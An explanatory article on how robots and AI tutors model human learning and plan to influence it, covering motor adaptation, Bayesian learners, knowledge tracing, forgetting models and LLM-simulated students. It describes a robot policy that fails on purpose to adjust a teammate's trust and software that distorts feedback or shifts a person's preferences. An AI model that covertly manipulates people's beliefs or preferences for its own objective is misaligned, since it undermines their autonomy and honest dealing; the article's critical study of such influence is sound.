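# How robots and AI teachers model and influence human learning, and the risks

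## What does it mean for a machine to influence how a person learns?

Machines that work with people influence what those people learn. A tutoring program selects the next problem a student sees, and a robot that adjusts its user's commands changes how the user sees it respond. Researchers in robotics, education and AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want) have begun to treat this influence as something a machine can predict and plan for. Methods that could speed up teaching could also change people in ways they don't notice or want.

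Suppose a person is steering an unfamiliar robot arm with hand gestures, without knowing that a weak motor makes it lag in one direction. They point towards a goal, the arm falls short, and they revise their idea of how it moves. After a few tries, they push a little harder in that direction. If the arm's software mixes its own commands into the person's before the motors act, the person is learning from movement that the software partly caused. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) turned this scene into an experiment with a real arm in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, and the terms they used for it apply well beyond robotics.

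An *internal model* is a person's current estimate of how something works, or of what they want. For the arm, it can be a single number, the size of the lag. Theories of movement have relied on internal models for decades. *Predicting others' actions through one's own motor style* gives the example of reaching for a glass. People adjust their grip based on a prediction, before they feel the weight, and any mismatch between prediction and outcome refines the next prediction. *Visuomotor Memory Is Not Bound to Visual Motion* describes a continuing debate over whether people mainly update their predictions of what a movement will do or the commands that produce it. A robot's designer can mostly ignore this debate, because the robot observes only the commands.

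A person's *learning dynamics* are the rule by which their internal model changes after each new experience. A machine has no direct access to that rule, so it uses a *learner model*, a mathematical approximation of the person's internal model and learning dynamics. Whether the learner model is assumed or fitted to data, it may not match how the person really learns, a problem called *misspecification*.

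A machine *influences* a person when its actions change the person's internal model or behaviour and its planning takes that change into account. Identifying what the machine caused requires a comparison, because people also learn without help. A novice left alone with the arm will eventually work out the lag. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares what happens to a person under a given system with what would have happened had the system done nothing. Its formal definition of influence also covers accidental effects. The paper says a system has an *incentive* to influence a person when every policy that is best by the system's objective changes the person relative to that baseline. People learn to push hard on a heavy door, but the door has no objective and so no incentive to influence them.

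A machine can influence what a person does without the person learning anything. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a common method in robotics, in which the robot models a person's goals and then chooses actions that steer them, at least in the near future, towards states where they are more likely to act in a desired way. A driver who brakes because a robot car edges forward has responded to the car but may have learned nothing. Tian and colleagues object that much of the earlier work predicts people's reactions without accounting for whether their understanding has changed.

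### Putting the learner inside the plan

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the standard way to write down a planning problem. It lists the states the world can be in, the actions available to the planner, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. Solving it means finding a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that helps predict the future.

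For the robot arm, a state made only of the arm's position does not meet that condition. Two people who have the same goal and the arm in the same position will give different commands if one thinks the lag is 0 and the other thinks it is 0.15. Adding the person's estimate to the state fixes the prediction, so each state in Tian and colleagues' MDP pairs the physical situation with the person's internal model. At each step, the person gives a command that is usually the best one by their current estimate, and the software blends in its own action. The arm then moves according to physics, and the person's estimate changes according to the learning dynamics.

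The current estimate can replace the person's past only if the past affects future learning through that estimate alone. The simple update rule in the worked example below meets this requirement. Tian and colleagues also allow for more complicated learners, whose next estimate may depend on everything they have seen and done. To plan exactly for such people, a planner would have to track that whole history as well as the current estimate.

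Once the estimate is part of the state, the machine needs no special instruction to influence it. If changing the estimate leads to higher reward later, the best policy will change it. This is true whether the reward measures the person's understanding or something else that can be achieved by changing the person's mind. Carroll and colleagues caution that when the person's preferences are what changes, including them in the state makes the mathematics work but does not settle whether the earlier or later preferences should be used to judge the result.

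An MDP assumes that the planner can observe the state directly, but nobody can do this with another person's estimate. In a *partially observed MDP* (POMDP), the state is hidden. The planner receives observations that depend on the state, and after each one it updates its probability distribution over the possible states.

Tutoring fits this form well. In *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) built a tutor that takes a student's request, such as learning about tariffs and sanctions, and breaks it into subtopics with prerequisites. The hidden state is the student's *knowledge state*, which records the subtopics the student has mastered and the successful practice so far on each subtopic. An action is the choice of the next subtopic. The main observation is the student's reply. The reward is 10 when the student masters the whole topic and minus 0.1 for every other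 turn, up to a limit of 100 turns, so the best policy finishes quickly.

In Tio and colleagues' learner model, each subtopic has a threshold *k*, the number of interactions the student needs there. If the student has mastered every prerequisite, the chance of a good answer after *n* interactions is *n/k*, capped at 1. Otherwise it is zero. The tutor cannot observe *k*, so a poor answer about trade balances might mean that the student needs more practice on trade balances or that they never grasped supply and demand. A sensible tutor spends some turns finding out which. The model states the problem clearly, but it is weak evidence about how people learn, because Tio and colleagues assumed its form without fitting it to real students and used a language model to play the student in their trials.

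### Skills, beliefs and preferences

Learning to handle the arm's lag is a skill, and skills are easy to check. In this case, the lag is real, and a person who has learned it steers better.

A machine can also try to change what a person believes. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) models a human teammate's trust in the robot as the hidden variable in a POMDP. The resulting policy had the robot handle low-risk objects first, which built trust. The policy also sometimes had the robot fail on purpose as a way to adjust that trust, because its objective was the team's long-term performance, which was not always best when trust was highest. Beliefs about a robot's reliability can be right or wrong, so someone could in principle check whether the deliberate failures made people's beliefs more accurate, but the policy's reward did not require this.

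Preferences lack even that check. In one of their simulations, Tian and colleagues had a person steer an object towards one of three trays without noticing that only one had room. The robot's guidance could shift which tray the person wanted. This looks harmless because the robot's sensors had better information about the trays, and Tian and colleagues say they assume the robot knows best. If all the trays had room, the mathematics would be the same, but no fact would make the robot's choice better than the person's.

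Influence is not bad in itself. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason to have an educational assistant or therapy chatbot. A tutor that had no effect on its students would be useless. Where such help becomes manipulation is a separate question, and definitions of manipulation differ.

### Practice scores and lasting learning

A machine that plans how to improve someone's learning needs a way to measure it, and the easiest measure to collect, current performance, is misleading. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as relatively permanent change that supports later recall and use in new situations. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or immediately afterwards, and it fluctuates for many temporary reasons. The paper reviews decades of experiments and shows that one can rise while the other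 falls.

In a 1979 experiment, people learned three arm movements, each of which meant knocking over small wooden barriers in a set order. One group practised each movement 18 times in a row. Another did the same number of trials, but with the movements in an unpredictable order. The first group was faster during practice, but the second did better overall on tests ten minutes and ten days later. A study of children tossing beanbags had a similar but stranger result. Some practised only from 3 feet, others only from 2 and 4 feet, and on a later test from 3 feet, the children who had never practised at that distance were more accurate.

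Learning can also occur without showing in performance. Rats that wandered a maze for ten days without finding food there made as many errors as rats that never got any. When food appeared on day 11, their errors dropped at once to about the level of rats that had received it throughout, because they had already learned the maze but had had no reason to show it.

Machine help widens the problem because the machine produces part of the performance. In the arm experiments, the executed movement was half the person's command and half the robot's, so the arm could trace a good path while the person's own commands stayed poor. Similarly, *Generativism* (2026) notes that a learner with a language model can produce essays and code that look just like the work of someone who understands the subject. An *unassisted test* can distinguish the two by measuring what the person can do once the help is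 gone, preferably after a delay, which can change the result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested undergraduates without AI both straight after an essay task and a week later. Students with access to AI during the task scored higher, but the gain lasted for those who had used it as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them.

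### A worked example: exaggerating the lag

Good teaching can therefore look bad while it is going on. In the arm experiment the robot at first made its lag look worse than it was, which spoiled the early movements and improved the later ones. A few lines of arithmetic show why that can work. Let the person learn by this rule:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (observed lag − old estimate)

The rate is the share of the error that the person corrects after each trial. Suppose the true lag is 0.15, the value Tian and colleagues gave their simulated arm, and the person starts with an estimate of 0 and a rate of 0.2, which is invented for this example. The first honest trial moves the estimate to 0.03 and the second to 0.054. Each step is smaller than the last because the remaining error shrinks. After five trials the estimate is about 0.101, or about two thirds of the true value.

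If the software holds the arm back further, so that the person sees a lag of 0.30, their estimate reaches 0.06 after one trial and 0.108 after two. Those two exaggerated trials move the estimate slightly further than five trials without exaggeration. This effect depends on the person attributing all the lag they see to the arm itself. Tian and colleagues build this into their learner model by assuming that the person thinks the robot adds no effort of its own.

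The plan also depends on the person's learning rate. Suppose the software's learner model has a rate of 0.2 but the person's real rate is 0.6. The first exaggerated trial moves their estimate of the lag to 0.18, which is already too high, and the second moves it to 0.252. They now believe the lag is two thirds larger than it is and will push too hard. Two honest trials would have brought them to 0.126, so they would have learned better without the teaching. The table follows both learners for five trials, with honest trials after the two exaggerated ones.

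| Trials so far | Rate 0.2, all honest | Rate 0.2, first two exaggerated | Rate 0.6, all honest | Rate 0.6, first two exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.108 | 0.126 | 0.252 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.116 | 0.140 | 0.191 |
| 4 | 0.089 | 0.123 | 0.146 | 0.166 |
| 5 | 0.101 | 0.128 | 0.148 | 0.157 |

The overshoot fades here because the real arm keeps providing accurate evidence, and a fast learner also recovers quickly. A person whose beliefs or preferences have overshot may not get this correction, especially if the machine remains their main source of evidence.

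In *Individual Differences in Motor Noise and Adaptation Rate Are Optimally Related*, van der Vliet, Frens and colleagues (2018) fitted a close relative of this rule, with terms added for forgetting and noise, to 69 people who were reaching for targets while a screen displaced their cursor. One slow learner had a rate of 0.055 and one fast learner had a rate of 0.14, about 2.5 times as high, so a threefold error in the rate would be somewhat larger than the gap between these two people. Neither would overshoot 0.15 after two trials with a displayed lag of 0.30. A longer plan is riskier. Under the simple rule, a constant displayed lag of about 0.35 would bring the slow learner to 0.15 in ten trials, but it would bring the fast learner to about 0.27.

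A person's learning rate can also change with circumstances. Liddy, O'Bryan and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic, But Not Autonomous*, studied the automatic part of this kind of learning, which continues even when people try to ignore the errors they see. They estimated a rate of 0.020 per round of four reaches for people who only had to reach, and 0.033 for people who also counted targets on the screen and heard whether they had counted correctly. The rate also seems to depend on how suddenly an error appears. *Modeling inter-trial variability of pointing movements during visuomotor adaptation* reports that the faster of two learning processes had a rate of 0.26 when a disturbance grew gradually and 0.17 when it came abruptly. If that carries over to robot arms, a sudden exaggeration could lower the rate that the plan relies on.

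Tian and colleagues fitted one average learner model to all their participants and left personal models to future work. One way to get personal models is to treat the learning rate as a hidden variable in the POMDP and estimate it from the person's behaviour. After one exaggerated trial, the slow learner in the table should be at 0.06 and the quick one at 0.18, and their next commands would differ enough to tell them apart, unless the commands are very noisy. The software could then show the quick learner the honest lag from the second trial on, which would bring them to 0.162 instead of 0.252. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach with students, using a tutor whose initial estimate leaves open whether the student is a fast or a slow learner.

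## How can a person's learning be written as a model?

The rule for the robot arm describes a person with two numbers, their current estimate and learning rate. A planner can use it easily, but a person who followed it would never forget and would correct the same share of every error. Researchers who study movement, judgement, schoolwork and memory have built models that fit their own data better.

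To choose a student's next lesson, a machine needs a model that can predict what would happen if it taught differently, including in ways it has never tried with that student. Forecasting the student's next answer only requires knowing what usually happens when lessons go on as before.

### Movement errors and the two-rate model

Most models of movement adaptation extend the robot-arm rule by letting some learning fade between trials:

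next compensation = A × current compensation + B × error

Compensation is the share of a disturbance that the person cancels, and the error is the rest. *A* is the share of learning that survives to the next trial, and *B* is the learning rate. When *A* is 1, no learning fades and the equation becomes the earlier rule.

This version can't explain fast relearning. Suppose someone learns to push against a sideways force and then unlearns it until they move as they did at the start. Their compensation is back at zero, so the equation predicts that they will relearn no faster than a beginner learns. Yet monkeys that had similarly unlearned an eye-movement correction relearned it faster than they had first learned it.

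Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr explained this with two processes that learn from the same error (*Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, 2006). Each process follows the equation above with its own *A* and *B*, and the person's compensation is the sum of the two. The slow process learns little from each error but retains nearly all of what it learns, while the fast process learns much more and soon forgets it.

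In a test of this idea, 14 people reached for targets while holding the handle of a robot. The robot pushed each person's hand sideways, and they learned to push back. After about 130 trials, the force switched direction for 15 trials, long enough to wipe out the visible learning. Then the robot held the hand in a stiff, straight channel and measured how hard the person pushed against it. The channel left almost no sideways error to learn from, yet over the next 10 to 20 trials people began pushing in the direction they had learned first. The push then slowly faded.

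In the best fit to these data, the slow process had an *A* of 0.992 and a *B* of 0.02, and the fast one had an *A* of 0.59 and a *B* of 0.21. The table shows what the model predicts with these values for someone who trains until they stop improving and then has four trials with the force reversed.

| Stage | Slow process | Fast process | Total compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
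| After 4 reversed trials | 0.50 | −0.51 | −0.01 |
| After 1 trial without error | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| After 8 trials without error | 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.46 |
| After 90 trials without error | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

After the reversed trials, this person moves like a beginner only because the two processes cancel out. Once the errors stop, the fast process vanishes within a few trials and the slow one shows again. With 15 reversed trials, as in the experiment, the same arithmetic gives a smaller rebound, to about 0.24. A robot teacher that judged people by their movements alone would miss the learning that remained. In *Automated Curriculum Design for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning*, Kamboj, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026) gave the learner model for their hand exoskeleton fast and slow parts and tracked its hidden state with a particle filter. This method keeps many weighted guesses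 and reweights them after each observation.

*Adaptive control of movement deceleration during saccades* reports a similar rebound in the eye movements of 40 people. The two-rate model does worse when people learn several tasks at once. Forano and Franklin (2020) point out in *Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation* that each new task in the model replaces the previous one, but people can learn to handle two opposite forces together if they have suitable cues.

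The cause of the rebound is also open to dispute. *A software tool for at-home measurement of sensorimotor adaptation* considers whether people cancel their old learning by deliberately aiming to one side. If so, the old learning should return as soon as someone asks them to aim straight. The difference matters to a teacher because a single instruction can remove a deliberate strategy but not a fast, automatic process.

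### Bayesian learners

The learning rate in these models is just a number that fits the data. Bayesian models derive it from how uncertain the person is. Under Bayes' rule, a person multiplies the probability they gave each possibility by how well that possibility predicted the new evidence, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. For a quantity like the arm's lag, with bell-shaped uncertainty, this reduces to:

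new estimate = old estimate + K × (observed lag − old estimate)

K = uncertainty of the estimate / (uncertainty of the estimate + noise in the observation)

Both uncertainties are variances. The equation has the same form as the rule for the arm, but *K* shrinks as the person becomes more certain. If their starting belief carries as much weight as four observations, *K* is 1/5 on the first trial, 1/6 on the second and 1/7 on the third. After five honest trials with a lag of 0.15, their estimate reaches 0.083, compared with 0.101 for someone with a fixed learning rate of 0.2.

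The fixed-rate person is a *gradient learner*. They change their estimate in the direction that reduces the squared error, by a step proportional to the slope. Engineers train neural networks in the same basic way. The two learners are hard to tell apart at first, but by trial 21 the Bayesian's *K* is down to 0.04, so the same exaggerated lag would move the gradient learner five times as far as the Bayesian. If the Bayesian thinks the arm itself might be changing, they never become fully certain, so their *K* levels off and the two then behave identically.

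People seem to learn movements in a roughly Bayesian way. Van der Vliet and colleagues found that people with noisier movement plans adapted faster and those with noisier execution adapted more slowly, as an ideal Bayesian learner would.

People depart much further from Bayes' rule when they judge probabilities explicitly. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards described experiments with two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and the other 30% red. If someone draws 12 chips from one of the bags and 8 are red, there is a 97% chance that it is the mostly red bag. People typically said 70% to 80%, because they gave the evidence too little weight. In 1973 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found a different mistake, in which people ignored what they knew beforehand. They told some people that a group held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told others the reverse. Asked whether a man in a short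 character sketch was an engineer, the two groups gave nearly the same answers.

A modeller can allow for both mistakes by raising the prior odds to a power *a* and the strength of the evidence to a power *b*. Bayes' rule sets both to 1. An answer of 75% in the poker-chip problem implies a *b* of about a third. But matching typical answers to the engineer problem requires an *a* near zero, so values fitted to one kind of judgement are of little use for predicting another.

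### Tracing whether a student has a skill

Tutoring software mostly records right and wrong answers. Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed a model for the ACT Programming Tutor that uses these answers to estimate what a student has learned. According to *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, the tutor estimated the probability that a student had learned each of several hundred programming rules. Their later paper, *Knowledge tracing* (1994), is the standard reference for the model, now called Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT).

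In BKT, a student either has a skill or doesn't. A student who has it still answers wrongly with some probability, the *slip*, and one who lacks it answers correctly with some probability, the *guess*. After every attempt, a student without the skill has a fixed chance of learning it. The software never sees which state the student is in, so it keeps a probability of mastery, *M*, and updates it in two steps. For a correct answer, *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) gives the first step as:

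M after the answer = M × (1 − slip) / [M × (1 − slip) + (1 − M) × guess]

The second step adds the chance that the student learned something from the attempt:

new M = M after the answer + (1 − M after the answer) × learning

Suppose the probability of mastery is 0.30, with a slip probability of 0.10, a guess probability of 0.20 and a learning probability of 0.15. The probability that the student has the skill and answers correctly is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, and the probability that the student lacks it but guesses correctly is 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. After a correct answer, the probability of mastery is therefore 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66, and the learning step raises it to 0.71. For a wrong answer, the two probabilities are 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 and 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, so the probability of mastery falls to 0.03/0.59, or about 0.05, and the learning step raises it to 0.19.

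Three correct answers in a row raise the estimate to 0.99, past the 0.95 at which tutors typically declare mastery and move on. If the student keeps answering incorrectly, the estimate settles near 0.17 rather than falling to zero, because the model raises it slightly after every attempt to allow for learning.

The standard model makes strong assumptions: every student shares the same parameters, each skill is independent of the others, and nobody forgets a skill they have learned (*Learning meets Assessment*, 2018). *StanBKT* (2026) uses a version with a forgetting probability, but that version still treats a skill as either known or unknown and an answer as either right or wrong. In the Taipei programming course, students' first attempts were nearly always wrong, often because of syntax slips, so *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* used a continuous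 knowledge state instead.

Using the same parameters for every student hurts weaker students. Corbett and Anderson noticed that students who made many errors got more practice than others but still less than they needed. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, reproduced the problem with simulated students. When they fitted one BKT model to a mixture of fast and slow learners, it passed 5.5% of the slow learners before they had learned the skill, compared with 0.3% of the fast ones.

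The results were much worse when the simulated students learned gradually, which BKT doesn't allow for. The fitted slip probabilities rose to between 0.41 and 0.45, because an all-or-nothing model can only represent a half-learned skill as a mastered one with frequent slips. BKT then classed skills as mastered when students were answering only 45% to 60% of questions correctly. Using separate models for fast and slow learners didn't help, because those models were also all-or-nothing.

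### Models of forgetting

Memory models start from the time since a person last saw something. *Half-life regression*, which the language-learning company Duolingo introduced in 2016, uses:

chance of recall = 2^(−time since last review / half-life)

The half-life is the time it takes for the chance of recall to fall to 50%. The model calculates it from the learner's history with a word, mainly how often they have got it right and wrong. Suppose a word has a half-life of two days. After four days, the chance of recall is 25%. If a successful review doubles the half-life to four days, the chance of recall after a four-day wait is 50%. A second such review doubles the half-life to eight days and raises that chance to about 71%.

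Duolingo fitted the model to millions of practice records, and it suits an app that must decide which words are due for review. But its basic form counts reviews without regard to how far apart they were. A planner that relied on it could raise a word's predicted half-life by showing the word ten times in one morning, although decades of experiments have found that people remember longer when they spread out their practice. In ordinary use, learners may never review a word ten times in a morning, so the mistake wouldn't show up in the model's forecasts.

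School records show forgetting too. Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, analysed data from 25,000 learners on the Junyi online learning platform. Adjusted for topic, accuracy fell from 75% within an hour of the last practice to 59% after more than 30 days. Only 2.4% of the answers came after a gap of a day or more, which left little data for estimating a forgetting rate.

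Time may also be the wrong measure of forgetting for some skills. Earlier studies of animals' eye movements, which Smith and colleagues cite, found that a new adaptation changed little during rests of up to an hour but clearly faded over trials without feedback on errors. If people's movements work the same way, a robot coach that modelled forgetting from elapsed time alone would predict it incorrectly.

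### Neural networks and dialogue

*Deep knowledge tracing* and its successors replace the named parameters with a neural network, which compresses the sequence of a student's answers into a long list of numbers and predicts the next answer. Researchers usually score such predictions by AUC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one large set of school records from 2017, Kostanian and Beklaryan measured 0.70 for deep knowledge tracing and 0.63 for BKT.

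Improving BKT narrows the gap. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* extends BKT while keeping parameters that people can read. The extended model comes within 0.04 of the best models on seven of eight datasets.

These networks still use only right and wrong answers as input. A tutoring conversation contains much more information, and Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024) used language models to analyse it in *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*. They used GPT-4o to label each student reply as correct or incorrect and to match each tutor question to skills in the US school standards. They then gave a smaller model the conversation so far and the name of a skill, and compared how likely "True" and "False" were as its next word. They converted this comparison into a probability that the student had mastered the skill, averaged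 the probabilities over the skills in a question, and trained the model to predict whether the student would answer correctly.

On 153 conversations between real students and the Khan Academy chatbot, the method's AUC was 0.66. BKT scored 0.53 and the older neural models between 0.47 and 0.53, so their predictions were close to guessing. There were only 623 labelled replies for 164 skills, too few to fit separate parameters for every skill, whereas a language model already contains some information about what the skills mean.

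Its mastery estimates are harder to trust than its forecasts. Among the 15 most common skills, estimated mastery tended to rise during the conversation for five, fall for five and stay flat for five. In one conversation, a student correctly found the length of a line segment, and their estimated mastery of dividing a segment in a given ratio then dropped from 0.62 to 0.35. The estimate dropped because the tutor had asked a harder question and the model had mixed that question's difficulty into its estimate of what the student knew.

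Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, tried to separate the two. They asked one question about the student's ability, scoring "GOOD" against "BAD", and another about the difficulty of the tutor's task, scoring "HARD" against "EASY". A standard formula from educational testing combines them:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (ability − difficulty)))

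Here α sets how sharply the chance changes with the gap between knowledge and difficulty. On conversations with real students, this approach raised the AUC only from 0.649 to 0.653. It also does not fully separate knowledge from difficulty, because adding the same amount to both leaves every prediction unchanged, and because the difficulty estimate also uses the student's earlier replies.

Both methods scored about 0.77 on a different dataset, MathDial, in which GPT-3.5 simulated the students. The datasets differ in other ways, but if simulated students are easier to predict than real ones, testing on them will make a tutor's learner model look more accurate than it would be with real students.

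### Language models as simulated students

Developers use language models as simulated students because real students are slow and expensive to recruit. Tio and colleagues tested their tutor this way. Unlike the older models, a simulated student can respond to any explanation, including one that no real student has heard, but it may not respond as a person would.

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated replies with what real students had said at the same point in online maths lessons. When the student had made an error, GPT-4.1 with simple instructions made the same one about 2% of the time. Smaller models trained on real conversations did better, but the best reached only 8%. Even with a summary of how the student behaved in that same conversation, including their errors, GPT-4.1 matched only 19%. No simulator could reach 100%,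 because real students are partly unpredictable, but a tutor that used these simulated students to practise diagnosing misconceptions would be practising on the wrong ones.

*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the underlying difficulty a "competence paradox", in which developers ask a model trained to be broadly capable to act as though it only partly understands. The model's mistakes can look like small deviations from an expert's reasoning rather than a stable misunderstanding. According to the review *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), simulated students also fall short on spontaneous mistakes and long-term memory.

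In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model first on many students' records and then on one person's. They measured its fidelity (how well it matched the person's own answers) and its responsiveness (how often it moved to the right answer after a tutor's guidance). In chess, it picked the player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 and 45% for Maia2, a model built to predict human moves. After guidance, it switched to the recommended move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4 and 27% for Maia2, which can't read guidance.

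But the responsiveness score doesn't measure how people learn. For chess and maths, a language model wrote the guidance afterwards, and a chess engine or an answer key supplied the right answer, so the real players and students never responded to the guidance. A simulator that understood every hint would get a perfect score, even if the hints would have confused the person it simulated. Yang and colleagues later trained a chess tutor against their simulator, and experienced players rated its explanations as more accurate and better guided than those of two alternatives. The researchers didn't test whether reading the explanations improved anyone's play.

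### When different learners produce the same data

Sometimes the data aren't enough to determine which model of a learner is right. A model's parameters are *identifiable* if only one set of values could have produced the observed behaviour. When they aren't, a model may fit the data perfectly and still predict the effect of a new action incorrectly.

Beck and Chang raised this problem for BKT in *Identifiability* (2007), giving different parameter sets that predict the same average performance but different amounts of learning. In the worked example above, 30% of students start with the skill and the rest guess correctly 20% of the time. In a hypothetical second class with the same slip and learning probabilities, nobody starts with the skill and students without it guess correctly 41% of the time. Both classes average 41% correct on the first question and 48% on the second, and their averages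 stay equal on every later question. Yet after one correct answer, the probability of mastery is 0.71 for a student in the first class and 0.15 for a student in the second.

Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) showed in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* that this isn't strictly a failure of identifiability, because under mild conditions the full sequences of answers determine the parameters. In the example, a student who gets the first question right has a 70% chance of getting the second right in one class and a 48% chance in the other, a difference that class averages alone don't show. Doroudi and Brunskill think the more stubborn problem is that the best-fitting values may not mean what the parameters' names suggest, as with the gradual learners and their very high slip probabilities.

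Movement models have a version of the problem that more trials can't fix. Smith and colleagues note that the fast and slow processes in their model might both learn directly from errors, or the slow one might learn from the fast one. The two arrangements can produce identical behaviour. The difference doesn't matter for a robot that only changes the errors people experience, but it would matter for a treatment that suppressed the fast process, because in the second arrangement the slow process would then have nothing to learn from.

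Kostanian and Beklaryan give the clearest case of a parameter that doesn't mean what its name says. In their model, practice closes part of the gap to full mastery while forgetting removes part of what is there:

change in mastery = practice effect × (1 − mastery) − forgetting rate × mastery

Under steady practice, mastery settles at practice effect / (practice effect + forgetting rate). A student with a practice effect of 0.3 a day and a forgetting rate of 0.1 settles at 0.75, as does a student with a practice effect of 0.6 and a forgetting rate of 0.2. At that level, daily records of steady practice look the same for both, but after five days of rest the first student's mastery is 0.45 and the second's is 0.28. A program that used the wrong student's rates would therefore schedule the review badly.

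When the researchers fitted this model to the Junyi records, the "forgetting rate" for each topic mostly reflected how often students got that topic wrong. Topics with high forgetting rates were also the difficult ones, with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation hardly changed when the researchers shuffled each learner's answers into a random order, which destroys any trace of forgetting. Using one forgetting rate for all topics predicted answers just as well as using separate rates. When they simulated students who forgot every topic at the same rate, the fitted rates still rose with difficulty.

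Identifying the parameters requires varied data, such as rests of different lengths and practice on one topic at a time at different intensities. More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped. In noise-free simulations with such a varied schedule, fitting the model recovered the parameters exactly. In a more realistic simulation, tuned to make forgetting visible, the fitted rates were only modestly related to the true ones, but this relationship disappeared when the answers were shuffled.

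### What each model lets a planner predict

The table compares the models on what they need and what they can predict. Its last column assumes that the fit is good.

| Model | Data it needs | What its parts mean | Actions it can predict without having seen them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-driven, including two-rate | Tens to hundreds of movements | Retention and learning rate | New sequences of errors, but not instructions or several tasks at once |
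| Bayesian | Beliefs or choices under varied evidence | Prior belief and trust in evidence | New evidence, if the person reads it as the model assumes |
| BKT | Many right and wrong answers for each skill | Mastery, slip, guess and learning, though a poor fit distorts them | More practice of the same kind, but not a new explanation |
| Half-life regression | Reviews with dates, over days or weeks | How long a memory lasts | New waiting times, but not new patterns of spacing |
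| Deep knowledge tracing | Large logs of answers | Nothing that people can read directly | Only actions much like those in the logs |
| Language model reading dialogue | A few hundred labelled replies or more | Chance of a correct answer, by skill | New questions, but with little evidence about their effect on learning |
| Simulated student | Pooled records, plus dozens to about a thousand from each person | Nothing that people can read directly | Any explanation, but with little evidence that people respond the same way |

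Most tests of these models check only their forecasts. *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students* (2021) notes that many studies fit models to existing records, while comparatively few test how well the models can be used to decide, from a handful of answers, when to stop setting problems. A model that does well on the records can still be bad at deciding when to stop, because the records come from whatever teaching happened at the time.

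Simple models have an advantage here if their assumptions are right. The robot-arm rule can predict the effect of an exaggerated lag from trials with the true lag alone, because it treats errors of all sizes alike. If people dismiss very large errors as machine faults, the prediction will be wrong, and trials with the true lag would not reveal the problem. A flexible model can learn that people discount large errors, but only from data that include them. Tian and colleagues chose a flexible model for the real arm, a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models). Its predictions therefore depend on the range of robot behaviour in its training data.

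## Can a robot work out how someone learns and use it to teach them?

In one small experiment, people gave a robot arm better commands when it planned with a fitted model of human learning than when it left them alone. Nobody tested them afterwards without the robot's help, so it is unclear how much they learned. Tian and colleagues presented the experiment in March 2023 at a human-robot interaction conference in Stockholm. Each step of their method relies on an assumption that might not hold for a real person.

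### Reading beliefs from commands

The arm's software observes only a person's commands, so it needs an account of how beliefs produce them. Tian and colleagues assume that people give commands that would be good if their current estimate were right, with some random variation:

probability of a command ∝ exp(value of the command under the person's current estimate)

A command's value is the total reward the person would expect from giving it now and acting well afterwards. The person sometimes gives bad commands, but good ones are much more likely. Researchers call such a person *noisily optimal*.

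To fit a learning rule, the software searches for the rule and starting estimate that make the recorded commands most probable. It runs a candidate rule through a recording of someone's session to get an estimate at each moment, then calculates how probable each command was under the estimate at that moment. It adds up the logarithms of those probabilities and adjusts the rule to raise the total.

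In general this takes far too much computation. Working out the value of a command means solving a planning problem, and each change in the person's estimate creates a new one. If the estimate changed ten times a second, a one-minute recording would require solving 600 of these problems for every candidate rule.

Tian and colleagues get round this with two simplifications. They treat the arm's movement as linear and the person's reward as quadratic. In one dimension, with position measured from the goal:

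next position = position + B × command

reward = −Q × position² − R × command²

Here *B* is how strongly the arm responds, *Q* is how much the person dislikes being away from the goal, and *R* is how much they dislike effort. Control engineers have long had an exact solution to this problem. The best command is −*K* × position, where *K* depends on a number *P*, the total future cost of starting one unit from the goal. *P* solves the Riccati equation, which in this simple case is:

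Q = B²P² / (R + B²P)

K = BP / (R + B²P)

The person's commands then follow a bell curve centred on the best command, with variance 1 / (2(R + B²P)). The software can calculate all of this immediately for any estimate.

For example, suppose *B* is 0.4, the value for the simulated arm, and *Q* and *R* are both 1, a value invented for this example. Then *P* is 3.05 and *K* is 0.82, so a person one unit from the goal who thinks there is no lag will push with strength 0.82 on average. The lag subtracts 0.15 from whatever the person commands, so someone who knows about it will push with 0.97. Someone who doesn't know about the lag and thinks the arm responds twice as strongly as it does will push with only 0.68.

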